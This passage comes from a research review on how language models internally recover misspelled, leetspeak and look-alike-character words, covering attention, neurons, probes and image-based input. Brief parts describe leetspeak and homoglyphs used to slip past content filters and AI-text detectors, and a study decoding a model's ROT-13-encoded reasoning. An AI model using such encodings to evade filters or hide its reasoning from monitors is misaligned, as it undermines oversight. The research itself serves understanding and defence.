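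However, this measure is biased toward scrambled words, because it sums attention over a word's tokens. In this experiment, a clean word has one token and a scrambled word has several. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all available positions and 19 tokens precede the word, a one-token word gets 1/20 of the attention (5%) and a four-token word gets 4/23 (17%), even though the head isn't sensitive to spelling. Heavier scrambling tends to split a word into more tokens, which could produce at least some of the increase.

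The heads in the last layer are also less interesting, because they attend to the word even when it is clean. A clean word has only one token, so that token is attending to itself. The two heads in the lowest layer are better candidates for the gathering step. But they may respond to any word split into several tokens, misspelled or not, and Wei and colleagues didn't compare scrambled words with clean words split into the same number of tokens. They also didn't switch off any heads to see whether recovery got worse.

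### Removing the recovered word

Yang and colleagues also deleted the recovered word itself, again with character-level tokenization. At each position j within a word t, they replaced the hidden state with

hⱼ − ⟨hⱼ, w⟩ w

where w is the model's output vector for t. They did this from a chosen starting layer to the end of the network.

The deletion greatly lowered accuracy when it started in the early layers but made almost no difference when it started late. This was true even in Llama-3.2-3B, where most words become readable only in the middle to late layers.

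The experiment is the most direct test of whether models use recovered words, so its controls matter. The formula removes the whole component along w only if w has length 1. In general, the component that remains is

⟨h′, w⟩ = ⟨h, w⟩ (1 − ‖w‖²)

If a vector has length 0.5, the formula leaves three quarters of the component. If it has length 2, the formula reverses the component and triples its size, which adds a large disturbance instead of removing information. Yang and colleagues don't mention scaling the vectors to length 1.

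This could distort the comparison between layers, because they apply the formula again at every layer. If w has length 0.5 and the layers add nothing along w in between, one application leaves 75% of the component along w and ten leave about 6%. Starting at an early layer would then remove more of the word than starting at a late one, and could do more harm for that reason alone. If they did scale the vectors, this problem does not arise.

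They also don't report removing any other direction for comparison. A random direction would be a weak control, since it would make up only a tiny part of a vector with thousands of dimensions. The vector of another common word would be a better one, because word vectors often share a large common part, and removing any one of them would remove some of it. If removing the vector for "table" from the positions of "natural" did as much harm as removing the vector for "natural", the damage would have little to do with recovering the right word.

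Another concern is that w comes from the vectors the model uses to choose its output, so removing it might impair the answer rather than the understanding of the question. The removal doesn't do this directly, because it changes only the positions of the word's own characters, and the answer comes after them. But models can copy words from the prompt into their answers. If the answer is "gas", removing w from "gas" in the prompt might make the word harder to copy, even if the model had understood it. In multiple-choice questions, the removal could also make it harder to connect an option with its label if it covered labels such as "A" and "B". However, removing w in the later layers, which are closest to the output, did little harm, which is evidence against this explanation.

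The deletion uses output vectors, but Qwen2.5-7B has separate vectors for input and output. The model may hold a recovered word in a form closer to its input vector, and the deletion would then miss part of it.

The removal experiment makes it likely that models use early recovered words, but it had no comparison direction, so it can't show how much of the harm comes specifically from removing those words. The blocking experiment is better evidence because, in the "France" example, the model lost the country but kept the rest of the question.

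### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for components that respond to the misspelling itself. For each neuron, they averaged its activation over the tokens of the altered word and the position just before the answer, in the clean, misspelled and split versions of their dictionary definitions. The neuron's score is

Δ = typo activation − max(clean activation, split activation)

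For example, a neuron with an activation of 0.9 for the typo, 0.2 for the clean word and 0.6 for the split word scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Without the split version, it would score 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, mostly because it responds to fragmented words. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

All the models have many of these neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also has many in the first fifth of the network and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that Gemma corrects typos as it merges tokens into words, and that Llama and Qwen correct them as they convert their representations back into output tokens.

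Some of the late neurons may respond to the model's lower confidence in its answer rather than to the altered word, because the score includes the position just before the answer.

A high score also doesn't show that a neuron helps, since it may respond to a typo because the typo has disrupted its normal function. Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 cases where Gemma answered correctly despite the typo with 100 where the typo led to a wrong answer. The 9B and 27B models had more typo neurons in the early layers when they answered wrongly. All three sizes had more of them between 20% and 40% of the way through the network when they answered correctly. If any typo neurons repair words, the ones in that range are the best candidates, while many of Gemma's early ones may be a sign of damage.

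They then switched off the typo neurons and, for comparison, an equal number of random neurons. The table shows the share of correct answers. With nothing switched off, every model scores 1.00 on clean text, because the test includes only definitions that the model answers correctly.

| Model | Clean text: random off | Clean text: typo neurons off | One typo: nothing off | One typo: random off | One typo: typo neurons off |
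|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
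| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The typo neurons matter more than random ones, but they do more than correct spelling, because switching them off also lowers accuracy on clean text. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.73 on text with a typo and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean text. In both cases, accuracy is 14 percentage points lower than when random neurons are switched off instead.

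In five of the ten models, the extra loss differs by at most one point between the two kinds of text. In Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, it is three points larger on clean text. Only Qwen's 3B, 14B and 32B models lose more on text with typos, by five points each. That might reflect some specialisation, but Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so a difference of this size may not be reliable. They conclude that the neurons probably also process general features of grammar and word structure.

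### Heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues scored attention heads similarly, by how concentrated their attention is. The measure is 0 when a head attends equally to all available tokens and 1 when it attends to only one. They again subtracted the larger of the clean and split values from the typo value. The scores furthest from zero were nearly all negative, and their magnitude was about ten times that of the highest positive scores. The heads that react most to a typo therefore spread their attention more widely.

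Two differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that heads attend more to a scrambled word's own tokens. Tsuji and colleagues measured attention from every position in the prompt, not just from the altered word. They also compared typos with split words, which removes much of the response to fragmentation, and that response may be a large part of what Wei and colleagues measured.

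If a head spreads its attention more widely, it could be gathering information from the context, or the typo could have removed what it usually attends to. Tsuji and colleagues found examples of both in Gemma 2 9B with the definition "not refined or pbrocessed". One head in layer 5 linked related words, which might help the model identify "processed". Another in layer 2 normally picks out sentence boundaries, and they conclude that the typo disrupted it. Their score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of head.

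Removing attention heads gave mixed evidence about whether typo heads are important. Researchers removed either the typo heads, defined as the 1.5% of heads with the most extreme scores, or the same number of random heads. On text with a typo, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell to 0.41 without the typo heads and 0.88 without the random ones, which suggests that its typo heads are important. Gemma 2 27B showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy of 0.67 without the typo heads and 0.33 without the random ones. Llama 3.1 8B got fewer than one answer in ten right in either case. A few heads are probably essential for almost any task, so a single random selection is a poor baseline. In each of these models, accuracy was also low on clean text.

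### Do the two steps apply to misspelled words?

One other study, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), changes hidden states in language models as they process misspelled text. Garg and Beck gave five models prompts with scrambled or replaced words, then copied in hidden states from the clean prompt at chosen positions. In the early layers, restoring the altered positions changed the correct answer's score more than restoring the unaltered ones, but the reverse was true in later layers.

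This agrees with the other evidence that the rest of the network uses information from a word early, but it doesn't show that the model repaired the word. Restoring an altered position late in the network might have little effect because its state already resembles the clean one, or because later positions have already copied information from it, whether or not that information was correct. The method also requires the clean and altered prompts to have the same number of tokens, which excludes the common case where a typo splits one token into several.

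Garg and Beck also switched off attention heads, and found that even removing all eight heads in one layer hardly affected accuracy. But their model was small, had no feed-forward networks and was trained only on number sequences, so this result isn't evidence about how language models recover words.

The next table separates the evidence for the two kinds of input.

| Step | Correctly spelled words in pieces | Misspelled words |
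|---|---|---|
| Attention brings the pieces together | causal: copying (Busigin and Pinter), blocking (Yang and colleagues) | observation only: more attention to the word's own tokens (Wei and colleagues) |
| Feed-forward networks supply the word | causal: copying (Busigin and Pinter), deletion (Kaplan and colleagues) | observation only: outputs match the clean word in 70% of cases (Kaplan and colleagues) |
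| The model uses the recovered word | causal, with incomplete controls: removal (Yang and colleagues) | indirect: altered positions matter early (Garg and Beck) |
| Some neurons help with the misspelling itself | not applicable | causal, but clean text suffers about as much (Tsuji and colleagues) |

Both steps therefore have good causal support for correctly spelled words, but neither does for misspelled words. The strongest reason to expect the same steps for misspelled words is that the network has no other obvious way to combine "you" and "neg". Information can move between positions only through attention, so some attention head must carry information about "you" to the position of "neg" if the word forms there. It is less clear whether the same heads do this, or whether the feed-forward networks of the first few layers can complete the word.

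Existing methods could test this with little change. Researchers could block attention from "neg" to "you" and check whether "young" disappears from the hidden state and "cygnet" from the answer. They could also delete the feed-forward outputs that match "young", as Kaplan and colleagues did for country names, and compare the effect with the same deletion for "y" + "oung". Any additional layers or components needed for the typo would be the ones that correct the spelling. They would have to use information about which letters each token contains, because "you" and "neg" share only letters with "young".

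## Letter knowledge, leetspeak and look-alike characters

A scrambled word still has all its letters, so a network could recover it by putting them in the right order. Leetspeak replaces some letters with other characters, so to get "reading" from "r34d1ng", a network has to map "3" to "e", "4" to "a" and "1" to "i".

Leetspeak dates from the early 1980s, and people used it partly to get words such as "l0tt3ry" past filters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes a spectrum of leetspeak, from "n00b" and "h4cker", which most people can read, to forms with much denser symbols. The software in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) generates leetspeak in five modes of increasing visual complexity. Two tests on leetspeak may therefore differ as much as two tests on typos.

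Leetspeak is also ambiguous. "1" can stand for "i" or "l", so "f1at" could be "fiat" or "flat". Even a network that has learned the substitutions may need the rest of the sentence to identify the word.

### What a tokenizer does to leetspeak

In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021), the tokenizer of a translation model with a small vocabulary encodes "really" as one token but splits "rea11y" into "re", "a", "1", "1" and "y".

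A heavier leetspeak version of "really", "r3411y", keeps only the first and last letters. A tokenizer that separates every digit would split it into six single characters. GPT-4's tokenizer, which groups digits in threes, would produce "r", "341", "1" and "y". The token "341" stands for "eal", so the network would have to recover both the digits in the token and the letters they replace.

Digits also have meanings of their own, so leetspeak can add false information as well as remove letters. Salesky and colleagues altered a French sentence about a 70-year-old man who would like a new hip, changing "70 ans" to "70 an5" and "une nouvelle hanche" to "un3 nouvelle h4nche". The model translated the sentence as being about a 75-year-old man who wants "a third new hip", apparently because it added the "5" to his age and read the "3" as a number. This was a small model trained on about 200,000 sentences,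 and a large language model would probably do better.

### Remembering the form or decoding it

A model could recover the meaning of a leetspeak word in two ways. Forms such as "n00b" are common online, so it could learn them as it learns any other word, without knowing that "0" stands for "o". For a rare form such as "r3l4t10nsh1p", it would have to work out which letters the digits stand for.

Models learn from usage that different tokens can be versions of the same word. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examined the input embeddings of six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly the same word capitalised or with a space or punctuation mark in front, while "running" and "runner" were further away. A common leetspeak form could similarly end up close to its standard spelling, but a rare one has no embedding of its own.

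Some evidence also suggests that models can learn leetspeak as a set of substitution rules. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) tested older hate-speech classifiers on typos and leetspeak. Leetspeak did more harm than typos to the classifiers that treated each word as a unit, but training on altered examples also helped more against leetspeak. The paper attributes this larger benefit to leetspeak's substitutions being the same in every word.

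Ciphers are a purer test of decoding because they replace every letter. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) gave models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o harmless texts in several ciphers, and concluded that the models could decode only ciphers that occur in training data. They did well on simple ciphers such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but struggled with the Bacon cipher, which is rare in training data and increases the token count almost eightfold. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) also found that models struggle with ciphers that greatly increase the token count, unless they learned them in training.

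These models are now old, so the results don't show what current models can decode. Even so, they show that memory and decoding aren't entirely separate. A model that decodes a new sentence in a Caesar cipher is applying a rule, but it may have learned that rule from examples in its training data.

### What tokens encode about their letters

To decode "r34d1ng", a network also has to know how "reading" is spelled. The spelling isn't obvious from the token for "reading", which reaches the network as a single vector.

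Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested how much of the spelling this vector contains. They asked four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to spell thousands of tokens from their own vocabularies. All the tokens had at least five lowercase letters. With three examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B, the model with the smallest vocabulary, spelled 58.9% correctly.

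They then trained probes to identify each of a token's first five letters from its embedding alone, with a separate probe for each position. For the three models with larger vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter over 80% of the time but did worse at each later position. For Amber, they did much worse even on the first letter. The embeddings therefore contain less information about a token's spelling than the models can write out, at least in a form these probes can read.

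To find out where the rest comes from, Hiraoka and Inui trained probes on the models' hidden states during spelling. For the third letter of "token", for example, the probe had to predict "k" from the hidden state at "o", after the model had received "t o". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually fell in the middle and then rose sharply. In LLaMA3-8B, this "breakthrough" came about 45% of the way through the layers. In three of the four models, it came at the layer with the most attention to the token being spelled, which suggests that the model retrieves the letters there.

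However, these probes had an easier task than the ones on embeddings, because the hidden states included the letters already written, which help predict the next one. In late layers, the probes may also pick up the model's prediction of the next letter. The results show when a model retrieves letters to write them, but a model that reads "youneg" has not been asked to spell anything. The breakthrough is close to the depth (about 47%) at which Kaplan and colleagues could best read out misspelled words in Llama2-7B, but this may be a coincidence, because correctly spelled split words peaked there too.

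### How models learn spelling without seeing letters

*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) investigated how embeddings come to contain any information about spelling. Its probes predicted only whether a token contains a given letter. Half the tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. Sato and Sasano matched tokens with and without the letter for length, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter.

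The probes scored 84.0% on GPT-J, 75.5% on GPT-2 and 66.7% on a small GPT-style model that Sato and Sasano trained themselves. On the small model, the probes scored 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more. The embeddings therefore encode spelling least well for long words, which are the easiest to identify from a few intact letters.

Sato and Sasano then trained the small model again on altered text. In one version, they gave every word a fixed random replacement, so "she", for example, always became "wij". This keeps the grammar but removes any connection between spelling and meaning. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which removes all regularities in the spelling. They trained the model on each version with both ordinary tokens and whole-word tokens.

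| Training text | Ordinary tokens | Whole-word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each word | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

With whole-word tokens, all the letter knowledge disappeared when spelling was unrelated to meaning. In normal text, words that share letters, such as "dreams" and "dreaming", often also share meaning or grammar, and models evidently learn about letters from this pattern.

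The 58.2% score is more surprising, because that text has no spelling patterns to learn. Sato and Sasano trace it to the tokenizer. If the tokenizer merges "b" and "c" early, for example, a token ending in "b" rarely comes before one starting with "c", so a token's neighbours reveal something about its letters. They confirmed this with a tokenizer whose merge rules they designed. The probes scored 62.4%, but only 50.1% after the researchers replaced each token with a random one of the same length.

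Models therefore learn spelling indirectly, from the contexts in which tokens appear. They could learn that "3" stands for "e" in a similar way, from leetspeak words used where the standard spelling would fit, and also from web pages that explain leetspeak. But both studies tested only tokens made of letters, so neither shows whether the embedding of "3" contains any information about "e".

### People recognise the shapes

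Human readers don't have to learn leetspeak to understand it. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested Spanish students who had never encountered it. A string of characters appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice, and then a word or nonword replaced it. The students had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second string was a word. If the first string had activated that word in their minds, they should have responded faster.

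In the second experiment, readers took 558 milliseconds to recognise "MATERIAL" after the word itself and 563 after "M4T3R14L", a difference that was not statistically reliable. They took 599 after "M6T2R76L", whose digits don't resemble the missing letters. The remaining letters were the same in both strings, so the shapes of the digits must have caused the slower recognition. Letter-like symbols worked as well as letter-like digits.

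The effect may not depend on knowing the word, because Kinoshita and Lagoutaris found in *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback* that it was as strong for single letters as for three-letter words.

Faster responses might only mean that the shapes are easier to process, so *Processing visual words with numbers* (Lien, Allen and Martin, 2014) tested whether people understand the words. The study measured the N400, a brain response that is stronger when a word's meaning doesn't fit the context, while participants judged whether words belonged to a category such as fruit. "T4BL3" produced about as strong a mismatch response as "TABLE", though people took 41 milliseconds longer to judge leetspeak words than normal ones.

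People also process the digits' values. In *Is VIRTU4L Larger Than VIR7UAL?* (García-Orza, Comesaña and colleagues, 2016), participants chose which of two words was in a larger font. They were faster when that word also contained the larger digit, although the task had nothing to do with numbers. Readers still recognise the word while processing the "7" in "VIR7UAL" as a quantity, whereas the French translation model took the digits as numbers and got the sentence wrong.

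### Look-alike characters

A model that receives only tokens would have to learn from text that a Cyrillic "а" can stand for a Latin "a". Leetspeak follows a convention that people write about and use consistently, but Latin words with one Cyrillic letter are much rarer, and many online examples are probably accidents or attempts to deceive.

Unicode normalization can convert decorative letters to plain ones, but it can't convert look-alikes. *Data interference* (2025) explains that normalization treats characters as equivalent if they are the same character encoded in different ways, or variants of the same abstract character. The Cyrillic "а" is a separate letter that looks like the Latin "a", so normalization does not change it.

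Older models did badly on look-alike characters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested RoBERTa, a 2019 model, as a detector of AI-written text. RoBERTa detected every unaltered sample, but only 59% after look-alikes replaced 20% of the characters. Replacing just 5%, about 15 characters per text, let 13% of samples go undetected.

Current models are much harder to confuse, but it isn't always clear why. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to alter homework questions so that chatbots would get them wrong. They started with a textbook question about whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. ChatGPT and Gemini answered it correctly even when look-alike characters made parts of it hard for people to read.

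The models may have recognised the question. When Alexander and colleagues deleted the first "rational" entirely, the models still put it back. The researchers then changed the question to ask about the product of 7x and y, and replaced the "7" with a look-alike. ChatGPT ignored the character and gave a proof for xy, the familiar version. The researchers had picked a look-alike that models couldn't identify when asked about it directly, so this result doesn't measure how often models fail. But it does mean that a correct answer to a well-known question is poor evidence that a model read the altered characters.

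### Models that read text as images

Turning text into a picture can give a model access to the shapes of characters. Salesky and colleagues drew each sentence as an image, cut it into overlapping vertical slices and used a small image-processing network to turn each slice into a vector. These vectors replaced the token embeddings in an otherwise unchanged translation model. On clean text, the modified model did about as well as the ordinary version.

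When Latin look-alikes replaced Cyrillic letters in Russian text, the image-based model's translations hardly got worse, even with every possible letter replaced, while the token-based model's score fell towards zero. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) reports a similar gap in labelling words by part of speech. With look-alikes in the text, an image-based model stayed above 92% accuracy, but BERT fell to 38%.

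Processing text as images helps less with leetspeak. Salesky and colleagues found that the image-based model still did better than the token-based one, but its advantage shrank as more words were written in leetspeak. They point out that "4" doesn't necessarily look more like "a" than "7" looks like "z", and that leetspeak depends on convention as well as resemblance.

*Pixel-TTS* (2026) shows the difference by comparing two systems that read text aloud. The table gives their word error rates when every replaceable character was replaced. These rates can exceed 100% because a system can add words that aren't in the text.

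| Alteration | Text input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 119.6% | 34.9% |
| Leetspeak | 101.2% | 77.2% |

Image input cut the errors by 71% for look-alikes but by only 24% for leetspeak. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) found a similar advantage on look-alikes in a system that detects a user's typed phrase in speech. On the easier of its two test sets, look-alikes raised the error rate by 25.2 percentage points with character input and by 2.2 with image input.

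Many chatbots can already read text in images, so giving them text as images doesn't require a new model. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL 3B its questions as images. The model's average score across five benchmarks fell from 37.3 to 27.3, but rose to 37.8 after extra training on instructions in image form. The paper also reports that typos and visual changes did much less harm with image input than with tokens.

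### Embeddings built from bytes

Another approach builds each token's embedding from its spelling. Shravan's method records which byte is at each position in the token, and a learned transformation turns this record into the embedding. Two tokens with most of their letters in the same positions therefore start with similar embeddings.

Shravan trained two small models that were identical except that one used byte-based embeddings and the other used ordinary ones. Both were tested on 110 pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a single typo. The typo left the most likely next word unchanged in 55.5% of pairs with byte-based embeddings and 47.3% with ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between the final hidden states of the clean and misspelled prompts was 0.879 with byte-based embeddings and 0.857 with ordinary ones. These gains are modest, perhaps because both models use the same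 tokenizer, which still splits misspelled words into different pieces.

The method also makes unrelated words such as "nation" and "notion" look alike, so later layers have to separate them. An early character-based model could do this. In *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015), the nearest neighbours of "you" were at first "your", "young", "four" and "youth", but after further layers the nearest was "we".

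Bytes preserve spelling but not shape, so they give no special help with leetspeak. Suppose that "leet" and "l33t" were each a single token. Before the learned transformation, the similarity of their vectors is

matching bytes / √(bytes in the first × bytes in the second) = 2 / √(4 × 4) = 0.5

This similarity is the same as that between "leet" and "lkkt". A look-alike character lowers the similarity even more in this kind of embedding, although people can't see the change. A Cyrillic "а" takes up two bytes in UTF-8, so it shifts every later letter by one position. If the "a" in "cat" is Cyrillic, only the "c" still matches, and the similarity is 1 / √(3 × 4), or 0.29, compared with 0.67 for "cat" and "ckt".

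### Testing whether leetspeak reaches the same representation

No published study seems to follow leetspeak words through a language model layer by layer. The claim that "m4t3r14l" and "material" reach a shared representation is therefore based on models' behaviour and on results for words altered in other ways. The behavioural evidence is also limited, though *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) reports that models asked to analyse text could generally understand leetspeak in it. In their studies of model internals, Kaplan, Wei, Tsuji and their colleagues inserted, deleted or rearranged characters, but didn't replace letters with digits.

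The nearest equivalent to a study of leetspeak uses a cipher. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along. Applying the logit lens to the model's hidden states effectively translated the encoded reasoning. A model can therefore represent ordinary words internally while working in a letter-for-letter code. But this model was specially trained to write the code, which is a different task from reading leetspeak.

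Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues patterns found in models' hidden states, lists one in layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B with the automatically generated label "leet speak substitutions". The site gives no score for the label and no examples of text that activate the pattern, so this is very weak evidence. Even if the label is right, the model may be detecting leetspeak without identifying the word.

A direct test could combine Kaplan and colleagues' version of the logit lens with the controls that Perea and colleagues used on people. Researchers would put several versions of the word "material" into the same sentence and try to read the original word from the last token's hidden state after each layer.

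| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| material, cut into as many tokens as the leetspeak version | shows how well the model joins correct pieces |
| m4t3r14l | tests leetspeak |
| m6t2r76l | shows how much the remaining letters reveal on their own |
| c4l3nd4r | shows how often "material" appears for an unrelated word |

If the model recovered "material" no better from "m4t3r14l" than from "m6t2r76l", it would be filling gaps between the surviving letters instead of using the digits. If it did better with "m4t3r14l", researchers could copy the hidden state for that string into the same sentence with "material" spelled normally and check whether the model continued normally. They would also have to stop the model from writing out the correctly spelled word before it answered.

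Invented words would help to test whether a model remembers leetspeak forms or decodes them. The prompt could define a "tavorin" as a wooden tool and then ask what a "t4v0r1n" is made of. No model could have learned that form in training, so a correct answer would require matching it to the clean word in the prompt. The logit lens couldn't show "tavorin" as a single word because it has no token of its own, but researchers could compare the hidden states for "t4v0r1n" with those for "tavorin" and other invented words. If common forms such as "n00b" became readable in the early layers and new ones only later, this would suggest that the model remembers the common forms and has to decode the new ones.

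## Probing studies: what trace of the misspelling remains

A model that recovers "young" from "youneg" almost never ends up in exactly the state that the correct spelling produces, so some trace of the typo remains. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that any two different token sequences produce different hidden states at the last token, except in models with certain rare weights. A randomly initialised model has zero probability of having such weights, and ordinary training doesn't produce them.

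They also searched for different prompts that produce the same final state, and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in any model they tested. They then reconstructed text from hidden states by trying candidate tokens one position at a time and keeping the one whose state matched. With access to the states at every position, this method recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small without an error. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty as computing the text efficiently, since the states already determine it.

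So some trace of the misspelling always remains, but the proof sets no minimum size for it. Two states that differ only in the sixth decimal place count as different. Probes can show whether the trace is large enough to matter.

### Typos inside Korean syllables

Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. The block 감 (gam) contains ㄱ (g), ㅏ (a) and ㅁ (m), which a typist enters one after another. A typing error can produce another valid block, such as 가 (ga) if the last letter is missing, or leave letters that don't form a block, as in ㄱㅁㅏ.

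Seojin Lee and Hwanhee Lee studied Korean typing errors in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026. They used five kinds of error: a letter from a neighbouring key, a missing final consonant, a repeated letter, letters in the wrong order and a missing space. These cover 96.2% of the errors in a large collection of real Korean input. They applied the errors to 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions at five rates, from 5% to 25% of the syllables (or of the spaces, for missing-space errors), and left the answer options unchanged.

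Accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased, by up to 10 percentage points for EXAONE-7.8B and 7 for Qwen3-4B. Missing spaces barely lowered accuracy.

To find the layer where the errors leave the clearest trace, Lee and Lee compared the hidden states at the last token of clean and altered inputs. Their Fisher separation score for layer ℓ is

J(ℓ) = ‖μ_typo − μ_clean‖² / (tr Σ_typo + tr Σ_clean)

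Here μ is the average state of a group, and tr Σ is the group's variance around that average, summed over all dimensions. The score is high when the groups are far apart and each is compact. It peaked at layer 9 or 10 in three models and at layer 18 in Qwen3-4B. At these layers it averaged 0.164 for letters in the wrong order, 0.05 to 0.08 for the other letter errors and 0.009 for missing spaces.

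Groups with scores this low can still be easy to tell apart, because the denominator adds up the variance of thousands of dimensions, while a probe can measure along the single direction that separates the groups best. Suppose the states have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, and typos shift the average by 2 along one of them. The score is then 4/4,000, or 0.001. If the values are normally distributed, a probe along that direction would still rank a random altered input above a random clean one 92% of the time.

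This last figure is the probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of altered inputs the probe detects against the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging an input varies.

Lee and Lee trained a linear probe on three of the four kinds of letter error and tested it on the fourth, using different questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the four choices of unseen kind, and the models' accuracy on the exam.

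| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, letters in wrong order | AUROC, all rates | AUROC, lowest rate | AUROC, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9% | 38.4% | 0.924 | 0.789 | 0.984 |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2% | 41.4% | 0.937 | 0.846 | 0.991 |
| A.X-Light | 49.5% | 46.2% | 0.943 | 0.826 | 0.997 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 46.4% | 0.905 | 0.798 | 0.985 |

The probe trained on only 176 distinct questions, in clean and altered versions, so the signal must be fairly simple. The signal also carries over between errors that look quite different, such as a missing consonant and a scrambled block, so different typos seem to shift the hidden state partly in the same direction.

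### What the probe might be detecting

A probe like this could be detecting that the model is about to answer wrongly. To test this, Lee and Lee started from the model's average state on clean questions it answered correctly. They computed one direction from there to its average state on clean questions it answered wrongly, and another to its average state on altered questions. They then plotted each question along the first direction and along the part of the second perpendicular to it. Altered questions shifted along the perpendicular axis whether or not the model answered them correctly.

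Some of this shift is expected because the axis was built to point towards the average altered question. Correctly answered questions also shifted, which is more informative, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model recovered the altered words. With four options and accuracies below 50%, many correct answers are lucky guesses, so the trace could come mostly from words that the model failed to recover.

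The probe could also be detecting that a word has been split into more tokens, as typos usually cause. Tsuji and colleagues controlled for this with correctly spelled words split into the same number of tokens, but Lee and Lee did not. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, rule out this explanation for a small model. They trained a version of GPT-2 on simple stories with one character per token, so replacing a character did not change the number of tokens. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. When every word had a typo, the text activated nearly 30% more distinct features than the clean version.

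Misspelling therefore leaves a trace even when the split stays the same, at least in a model that saw essentially no typos in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, which saw many typos in training, the number of active features also rose with the number of typos, but the splits changed too. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, but counting them isn't enough to show this, because some may represent the misspelling itself.

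### Using the trace to trigger longer reasoning

Lee and Lee used their probe to decide how the model answered each question. The model answered directly unless the probe's score passed a threshold, in which case it reasoned step by step first.

On input with letters in the wrong order, A.X-Light scored 46.2% when it always answered directly, 52.1% when it always reasoned and 51.0% when the probe decided whether it should reason. Compared with constant reasoning, using the probe cut A.X-Light's average output length by 49%, and the reduction across the four models was about 37%. Warning the models about typos gave little or no reliable improvement, and running a Korean grammar corrector first often made results worse.

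Longer reasoning also helps with questions that have no typos, though. It raised A.X-Light's accuracy on clean questions from 49.5% to 57.1%, a larger gain than on altered ones. Using the probe to choose which questions got longer reasoning saved computation but lost nearly all of that gain. To isolate the probe's contribution, Lee and Lee compared it with choosing the same number of questions at random, using only questions that all four models answered correctly when clean. The probe had a small benefit at the highest error rate, where it did 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points better than random selection, and none at the lowest.

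### How far the effect of one typo reaches

The Korean study measured the trace only at the end of the input. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, followed it from the typo onwards in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in prompts of 100 to 300 words. They chose typos that left the word's number of tokens unchanged, so every position in the altered text had a counterpart in the clean one.

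At the altered token, the hidden state rotated by 43° to 56° on average, which corresponds to a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.56. Its length hardly changed. Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by

2R sin(θ/2)

so a rotation of 50° moves it by about 85% of its own length, while one of 5° moves it by only 9%. For a linear probe, this distance limits how much the score can change.

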